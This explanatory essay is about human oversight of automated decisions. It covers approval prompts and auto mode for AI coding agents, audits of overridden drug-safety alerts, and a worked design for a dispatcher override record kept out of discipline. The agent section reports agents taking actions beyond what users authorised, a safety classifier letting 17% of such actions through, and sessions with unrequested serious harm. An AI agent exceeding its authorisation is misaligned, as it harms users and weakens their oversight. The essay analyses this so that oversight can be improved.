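As users gain experience with Claude Code, they give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. "Full auto-approve" meant the agent ran without any manual approval. A turn was a stretch of work that ended when the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

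| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing approval, so she rarely needs to interrupt the agent. An experienced user lets the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong.

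This is plausible, but Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input from them. The default settings at the time required manual approval, and some new users may not have changed them yet. There is probably a selection effect too, because anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

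The figures are also averages for users with similar experience, so they do not show whether people interrupted the same sessions in which they had turned prompts off. For example, a user might watch one important task closely and let three others run unwatched.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, the user already had enough help to continue alone. A higher interruption rate is therefore evidence that people are present, but not that they are catching more dangerous actions.

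Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So people do not always intervene more as they gain experience with an agent, especially if the agent is also improving.

### What a person can check in 10 seconds

Suppose a developer answers 200 approval prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each, for a total of about 33 minutes. An employer might consider that a reasonable amount of time to spend on safety, but whether it is depends on what the developer can learn about each action in 10 seconds.

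A person who approves an agent's commands can probably see whether a command fits the task, names the right folder or deletes something. If she asked for a bug fix and the agent wants to run the tests, `npm test` is easy to approve. The command `python3 setup.py` is just as short, but it runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, so she would have to read that file to know what she is approving. She also can't tell from the command whether a backup exists or whether a colleague is using the same database.

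*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses a similar example to criticise prompts that show commands instead of their effects. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). Because the sample includes only reported problems, it does not show how often uninformative prompts lead to harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in products show only a one-line raw command. Previews of changes are more informative, but usually appear only for file edits.

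Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts each need a proper two-minute check. Those checks take 40 minutes and the other 180 prompts take 30, so her total rises from 33 minutes to 70. If her schedule allows only 33, she has to rush the checks that matter or stop reading the routine prompts. She lacks time and independent information, two of the five conditions for real control, so more training would not solve this.

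### Three ways to supervise an agent

An organisation can have people approve every step, approve only consequential or irreversible steps, or watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary.

| Arrangement | What happens if the person is away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | The agent waits | So many prompts that people stop reading them |
| Approval of consequential steps | Routine work continues, and consequential steps wait | Something has to identify those steps correctly |
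| Supervision with the power to interrupt | The agent continues | The person may notice a mistake too late |

Approving every step is reasonable for a short task in an unfamiliar system. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that on a long task, having to click every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

Asking for approval only of irreversible actions could sharply reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 actions by agents that outside customers had built on Anthropic's models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, based on what it could infer about each action. If the same share applied to the developer's 200 prompts, she would have one or two to answer each day and could spend more than 15 minutes on each. The true share would probably be higher, because her prompts already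 leave out most harmless actions, such as reading files. Even with 10 prompts, she would have over three minutes for each within the same 33 minutes.

Deciding which of an agent's steps need a person's approval is hard. Deleting a file is minor if the user can restore it in a minute, but serious if it is the only copy. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. Having users write the rules may not work well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer actions that went beyond their request than those who were asked to approve each action or had automated review. Those writing rules mostly chose to have the agent ask them, and most of the excessive actions went ahead because someone explicitly approved them.

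Auto mode has a second AI model decide which actions to allow, but that model makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised. The company acknowledged that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression." It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

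Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers because users chose the mode themselves. If they followed the company's advice to review high-stakes work by hand, the manual sessions would have been riskier to begin with.

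Supervision works best when a person can follow an agent's work and reverse its effects. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when needed, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring (they could choose both). About 42% sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Software is an unusually favourable case for supervision because developers can test code before releasing it, whereas an agent that emails customers may send the wrong message before anyone can interrupt.

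Anthropic argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. It benefits commercially from agents that run longer without stopping, but the evidence on prompts supports its case against requiring approval for every action. The alternative it proposes needs a test with planted mistakes, like the one suggested for platforms' reviewers, because a person who can interrupt an agent may be as inattentive as one who clicks "Yes".

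### Approval rates in performance reviews

Employers can already collect much of the data they would need to judge staff on how they respond to agents. The Codex activity logs that OpenAI lets organisations export include users' approval decisions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined usage data from Claude Code with productivity metrics based on activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It is therefore technically feasible to compare a developer's approval rate with their output, but this is not evidence that employers use either measure in performance reviews.

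In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, which would help them work out afterwards what an agent had done. The same logs could show a manager which actions each person had refused.

An approval rate would be a poor way to judge a developer, because approving an action is different from accepting the result. She may approve an edit so she can test it, then discard the code. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure. That warning concerns tools that learn from users' past choices, but a manager could misread approvals in the same way.

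The approval rate also depends on how each person has set up the software. Suppose two developers do identical work and refuse the same six of the agent's 200 proposed actions. One answers every prompt, so her approval rate is 97%. The other has pre-approved 160 routine actions and answers only the other 40, so her rate is 85%. The second developer refused the same actions with far fewer interruptions, but she looks much less willing to accept the agent's proposals.

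If their employer set a minimum approval rate of 97%, an adherence target like the one alleged in the nH Predict case, the second developer could refuse only one of her 40 prompts. She could meet the target without changing any of her decisions if she deleted her pre-approval rules and clicked "Yes" 160 more times a day.

Even an employer that never looks at approvals can discourage refusals by rewarding speed. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would ship what the agent produced without reading it, as long as it worked when he tested it. Anthropic advertises that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If an employer rewards only the number of pull requests completed, developers who stop to read approval prompts will look slow.

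## Designing and auditing an override record that is kept out of discipline

Employers can study overrides without judging the people who make them. Hospitals have done this for more than two decades with drug-safety alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination of medicines. Their auditors have mostly looked for faulty alerts, and have not always agreed on which overrides were good. Other employers can use the hospitals' methods, but they also need rules that keep the results out of decisions about pay and discipline.

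### Audits of drug-safety alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, the oldest using alerts from 2000. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, checked the prescriber's stated reason against the patient's chart and published guidelines, and judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The type of alert explains only part of this variation, since the figures for drug interactions alone ranged from 0% to 95%. In all five studies that looked at harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events.

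Some of these audits sampled only overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covered the 62 primary-care clinicians who most often overrode drug-interaction alerts at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Researchers reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each clinician and judged 68% of the 496 appropriate. The study could not show how often clinicians had been wrong to accept an alert.

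Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied 20 frequently overridden alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They sampled 200 cases that the computer log listed as overrides and 182 that it did not. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each alert and then read the patients' records. They judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate, a figure that was high because most of the alerts were irrelevant and the physicians were right to ignore them. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant to the patient, and the physicians overrode 15 of those. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also overlook true alerts.

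The log undercounted overrides. Many physicians cancelled an order after an alert, then placed the same order again within 48 hours. The researchers counted these cases as overrides, which brought the total to 355 of the 382. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that physicians had apparently accepted were therefore overrides.

Reviewers may also disagree about the same case. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97. The Seoul reviewers reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the physician had responded appropriately. Their agreement may have been lower because the Seoul system did not ask physicians why they overrode alerts, so the reviewers had to infer the reason from the chart.

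At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, two pharmacists independently checked 647 alerts and consulted a third if they could not agree. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, report that 83% were correct in content but only 105 (16%) were also relevant to the patient. For example, an alert might correctly warn that two drugs together can raise potassium but be irrelevant because the patient's potassium was normal. The pharmacists also made 244 interventions to correct or improve patients' treatment, only 86 of which began with an alert. Auditors who look only at responses to alerts will miss problems that the software did not flag.

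### What hospitals changed

Before introducing the system, Erlangen switched off 12 of the 19 types of check, made three available only on request and let four interrupt the prescriber. The software still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients, so removing whole types of alert was not enough. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (2022) instead recommended changes to individual alerts. It proposed making 14 refinements and turning off four alerts, and predicted that this would remove 32% of the irrelevant ones.

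The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, used overrides to decide which alerts to examine first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of the alerts studied accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023.

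The most frequently overridden alert, which staff overrode 99% of the time, reminded physicians to check which medicines a patient took at home. Pharmacists shared this task, and the alert went off if a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic, but the clinic had ended universal masking around then. The clinic's oversight committee used to rely on a report within three months of an alert's launch, but has since added continuing checks that can detect this kind of change.

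A high override rate is a good reason to examine an alert, but not enough reason to switch it off. The physicians in Seoul overrode most of the relevant alerts as well as the irrelevant ones, so a hospital that removed every alert that is often overridden could lose some relevant ones.

### How the dispatcher overrides

The dispatcher who heard on the radio that a bridge was closed could work under a similar system. Suppose her ambulance service wants to learn from decisions like hers without discouraging her from making them.

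Her screen shows crew A, which the software recommends, next to crew B. She can send either crew with one click, without a supervisor's permission, and the crew gets the order immediately. If she sends nobody within 15 seconds, an alarm alerts her and a colleague, but the software does not send crew A by itself.

After the call, the screen shows a short list of reasons, such as a closed road or a crew without the right skills, and space for one line of text. She can leave both blank. Both appear whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation, so rejecting it takes no extra work.

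Optional reasons may not satisfy every regulator. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log why a reviewer overrode an AI decision. The service could at least partly meet this expectation by asking dispatchers, after their shift, about a random sample of overrides and acceptances. Even asking for a reason every time does not guarantee an answer. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

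The reasons people do give can be useful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Physicians who overrode it most often said they would measure the blood pressure again. In free-text comments, some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another physician was responsible. The alert's designers could act on either comment, but if they had only a count of overrides, they would know only that something was wrong.

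If the dispatcher has an urgent doubt, she can press a button to speak to a senior colleague. She can send crew B, or both crews, before the conversation and stand one down afterwards. The service does not count these requests.

She can also report the closed bridge as a live fault, which warns the other dispatchers and stops the software from routing crews across it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends going further. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says operators should be able to halt an entire system over a suspected systemic fault "without risk of reprisal".

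### What the record stores

The service needs enough detail to judge whether crew B was the better choice, but most people who use the record do not need to know who chose that crew.

| What the service stores | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Recommended crew, estimated arrival times, software version | Improvement team |
| What was on the dispatcher's screen, and transcripts of relevant radio messages | Improvement team and reviewers |
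| Crew she sent, and any change she made in the next 10 minutes | Improvement team, and reviewers once they have judged the case |
| Her reason, if she gave one | Improvement team, with any facts in it passed to reviewers |
| When the crew arrived and what happened to the patient | Improvement team, and reviewers once they have judged the case |
| Exact time, call number and dispatcher's name | Custodian only |

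The service and the dispatchers' union together choose the custodian, much like the gatekeeper at an airline. The improvement team sees the month and a three-hour period instead of the exact time, so that it cannot easily identify the dispatcher from the roster. Managers see only totals covering at least 10 dispatchers. The dispatcher can see and correct everything in her own record. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* says workers should be able to see and challenge the results of monitoring, and that employers should give access only to people who need it.

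The custodian deletes the link to her name after six months. The ICO sets no fixed period, but employers must be able to justify the one they choose and may not keep data just in case it becomes useful. Six months leaves time for an audit and matches the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs. If a patient complains or a serious incident leads to a review, the custodian keeps the link for that call until the case ends. If a family first complains after a year, the link may already be gone.

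The ordinary incident file still shows that she sent crew B, since the patient's family or a court may need to know, but it leaves out the software's recommendation of crew A. A manager who was in the room may remember the recommendation, so restricting access makes misuse harder but cannot prevent it completely.

### Permitted and barred uses

A written policy lists what the service may do with the record.

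| Allowed | Barred |
|---|---|
| Correct the map or the software | Set pay, bonuses or promotion |
| Estimate the catch rate for the whole control room | Rank dispatchers or set a target override rate |
| Teach with cases that identify nobody | Decide who gets night shifts, overtime or training |
| Give a dispatcher private feedback if she asks for it | Start a disciplinary case because she overrode |
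| Answer a patient, a court or a regulator | Feed another score, or a model that predicts who will perform badly |

The last barred use is easy to overlook because employers tend to reuse data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, which the ICO calls "function creep". In the ICO's example, an employer records connections to the office network to see whether it has enough desks. It should not reuse that data to manage performance without finding a new lawful basis and showing that the new use is necessary and proportionate. In general, employers may change the purpose of monitoring only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the workers consent, or the law clearly provides for it. The ICO also warns that workers can rarely consent freely, because their employer has so much power over them.

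The improvement team reports to the medical director. The operations managers, who set pay and discipline, cannot open its files, and the system logs every attempt. An operations manager might want fewer overrides if her own superiors watch the number, but the improvement team has no reason to want that.

The EDPS checklist could encourage that kind of pressure. It suggests "override frequency" as one measure of oversight and recommends reporting such measures to management. A total for the whole control room is useful for spotting a sudden change, but it becomes a threat if someone treats a high number as bad. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

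To unlock a name, the custodian and an independent clinician must both agree that one of four grounds applies:

- a patient suffered serious harm, and the service is reviewing how it handled the call
- evidence from outside the override record suggests deliberate harm, discrimination or falsified records
- reviewers have found a pattern in the nameless data that they can explain only by looking at individuals
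- a court or regulator requires the name.

An override alone is never a ground for unlocking a record. The first ground applies equally to calls where the dispatcher accepted the recommendation. The custodian unlocks only the records of the calls in question, records why, and tells the dispatcher unless doing so would endanger a criminal investigation.

### Auditing 20,000 recommendations

Suppose the software makes 20,000 recommendations in a year, and the control room's dispatchers override 1,900 and accept the rest. The auditors draw 200 of the overrides and 400 of the acceptances at random. For each call, two experienced dispatchers from another service see what the original dispatcher could have known at the time, along with two possible crews in random order. They do not know which crew the software recommended, which one the dispatcher sent or what happened to the patient. Each decides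 separately which crew was the better choice, and a third reviewer settles disagreements.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that in every case, one of the two crews is right. The reviewers find that 106 of the 200 overrides were right and 22 of the 400 acceptances were wrong. The auditors scale these results up to the whole year.

- Errors caught: 1,900 × 106/200 = 1,007
- False overrides: 1,900 − 1,007 = 893
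- Errors missed: 18,100 × 22/400 ≈ 996
- Recommender error rate: (1,007 + 996)/20,000 ≈ 10%
- Catch rate: 1,007/(1,007 + 996) ≈ 50%
- False override rate: 893/(20,000 − 2,003) ≈ 5%

The dispatchers therefore caught about half of the software's errors. If they had accepted every recommendation, about 2,003 calls would have gone to the wrong crew. With their overrides, about 1,889 did (996 errors they missed and 893 they introduced), only 114 fewer.

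Even that gain is uncertain. The 53% override precision has a margin of error of about 7 points either way (95% confidence), so the true figure could be below 50%, which would mean the overrides made things slightly worse overall. The number of missed errors could be from about 600 to 1,400. The reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly faulted just 2% of the good acceptances, about 350 of the 996 missed errors would not be errors.

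The auditors could save two-thirds of the work by reviewing only the overrides, but then they could not estimate the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode. The 1,007 caught errors could mean a high or a low catch rate, depending on how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

| Share of acceptances that were wrong | Errors missed | Recommender error rate | Catch rate |
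|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91 | 5.5% | 92% |
| 5.5% | 996 | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 3,620 | 23% | 22% |

The EDPS checklist recommends that samples include different types of outcome and gives 10% of decisions as an example of a sampling rate, which would be a sample of 2,000 here. If two reviewers each need 10 minutes per call, that would take about 670 hours, compared with about 200 for the sample of 600.

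Sampling also happens too late to help the patients in the sample, and it doesn't help anyone else. The EDPS therefore suggests checking more decisions where the risk is high or the software's recommendation is less certain. For example, the service could review twice the usual share of cardiac arrest calls, as long as the auditors give each of those calls half the weight when calculating overall rates.

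An organization can also measure the catch rate by planting errors. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and tell the screener straight away whether she spotted them. An ambulance service could not safely plant bad recommendations in real emergencies, but it could use them in simulated calls.

### Why one dispatcher's results are too uncertain

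If the control room has 95 dispatchers, each makes an average of 20 overrides a year. A manager might want to review all 20 of one dispatcher's overrides and compare her precision with her colleagues'. For a precision of 53%, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 20) ≈ 0.22

Her true precision could therefore be anywhere from about 31% to 75%. At the bottom of that range, her overrides would make the service worse on average, and at the top they would make it much better.

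Suppose all 95 dispatchers were equally good, with a true precision of 53%. By chance alone, about three of them would have six or fewer correct overrides out of 20, and another three or four would have 15 or more. A manager who ranked them would warn the first group and praise the second, although they had the same skill.

To reduce the margin to 5 points, the manager would need about 380 overrides from one dispatcher, which would take 19 years to collect. Both the dispatcher and the software would have changed by then. The Harvard researchers had only eight overrides for each clinician, which gives a margin of about 32 points at their average of 68%. They could still draw conclusions because they combined all 496 overrides.

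More data would not make the ranking fair either, because a dispatcher who covers an area with bad maps has more chances to make a correct override than one whose maps are accurate.

### Incompetence and discrimination

These rules might protect a dispatcher who is bad at her job, or one who sends slower crews to people she dislikes, and patients would then suffer. Employers have at least four ways to deal with this.

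| Answer | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the ordinary professional standard | Careless or incompetent decisions, whether or not she overrode | The employer may apply it more strictly to overrides |
| Independent review | Cases where the employer has an interest in the result | It is slow, and reviewers disagree |
| An exception for deliberate harm | Sabotage, falsified records and intentional discrimination | It does not cover honest incompetence |
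| Retraining before discipline | Mistakes that come from missing knowledge | Patients may be at risk in the meantime |

Under the ordinary standard, as under the standard of care for nurses, reviewers ask what a competent person with the same information could reasonably have done. If the dispatcher sent crew B because she had not read the caller's address, she failed to meet that standard, and would have failed even if the software had recommended crew B. This standard fits the problem best because it does not depend on whether she followed the software.

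Someone other than her manager should apply it. California's governor vetoed AB 2575 partly because he doubted that a labour official could judge clinical standards, which is a reason to choose reviewers from her profession. The Seoul reviewers often disagreed about physicians' responses, so one reviewer is not enough. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee automated decisions with serious effects, and gives disciplinary proceedings as an example.

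Discrimination is harder to detect from override records because each dispatcher makes so few overrides. Suppose 40% of calls come from a poor district, and 12 of a dispatcher's 20 overrides delayed help to people there. That is four more than expected, but even if every dispatcher treated the districts equally, about five of the 95 would have 12 or more by chance. If 60% of all 1,900 overrides delayed help to people in that district, chance could not explain it. The service would then have good reason to unlock names and look for better evidence, such as recorded calls, complaints and how each dispatcher treated similar calls from other districts.

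The cause might be a prejudiced dispatcher, but it might also be software that makes more mistakes in that district, or a manager who told staff to keep crews elsewhere. The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of a failure before blaming the operator. The ICO also expects organisations to have a way to review and overturn the decisions of a "rogue human reviewer", which helps the people affected whether or not the employer disciplines anyone.

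The four answers work better together. Independent reviewers could apply the professional standard without knowing what the software recommended. If they find an honest mistake, the service retrains the dispatcher privately, on paid time, and has her work on simulated calls if she would be a danger on real ones. She faces discipline if she intended harm, refuses the retraining, keeps making the same serious mistake after it, or did something so careless that the service would discipline any dispatcher for it.

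Some weak dispatchers would keep their jobs longer under this arrangement than under a manager who could act on suspicion. But with about 20 overrides a year as evidence, that manager would often punish dispatchers who had just been unlucky.

### Penalties that never mention overrides

Managers can punish overrides without opening the override record. Suppose a dispatcher takes 10 seconds to accept a recommendation and 40 seconds to check and override one, and her bonus requires an average of 15 seconds or less. If she overrides a share *x* of recommendations, her average is 10 + 30*x* seconds, so she loses the bonus once she overrides more than one in six.

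Performance targets can weaken human oversight, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because the targets rewarded the number issued.

An auditor can test whether a productivity score penalises overrides by recalculating it. For each override, she replaces the dispatcher's handling time with the typical time for similar calls where the recommendation was accepted. If the dispatchers who override most then move sharply up the ranking, the score penalises overrides. The service could then exclude the time spent checking recommendations from the score, for both acceptances and overrides.

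Shifts are harder to check because managers have many legitimate reasons for allocating them. For one test, the custodian could give the auditor coded data on overrides from January to March and on shifts from April to June. Suppose the 30 dispatchers with the highest override rates worked 38% of their shifts at night, while the 30 with the lowest rates worked 30% of theirs at night. The auditor shuffles the override rates at random among dispatchers with the same grade and type of contract, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 10,000 times. If only 100 shuffles produce a gap of 8 points or more, the original gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

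The gap would still not prove retaliation. Night shifts may lead to more overrides, for example because of overnight roadworks, and the same people may have worked nights all along. The auditor should therefore check whether the gap existed before January. If it appeared only afterwards, she can ask the managers to explain individual decisions.

She should look beyond shifts. The U.S. Senate bill on overrides also treats reassigned duties and the loss of telework, training or travel as possible punishment. Promotions may come only once a year, after the custodian has deleted the names. For her to check whether overrides affected promotions, the custodian would have to keep each dispatcher's override total for longer, though not the call details.

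None of these tests works well in a control room with eight dispatchers, where a large gap can easily arise by chance. A dispatcher there who suddenly gets every night shift needs a right to written reasons for the decision and someone outside their chain of management who can reverse it.
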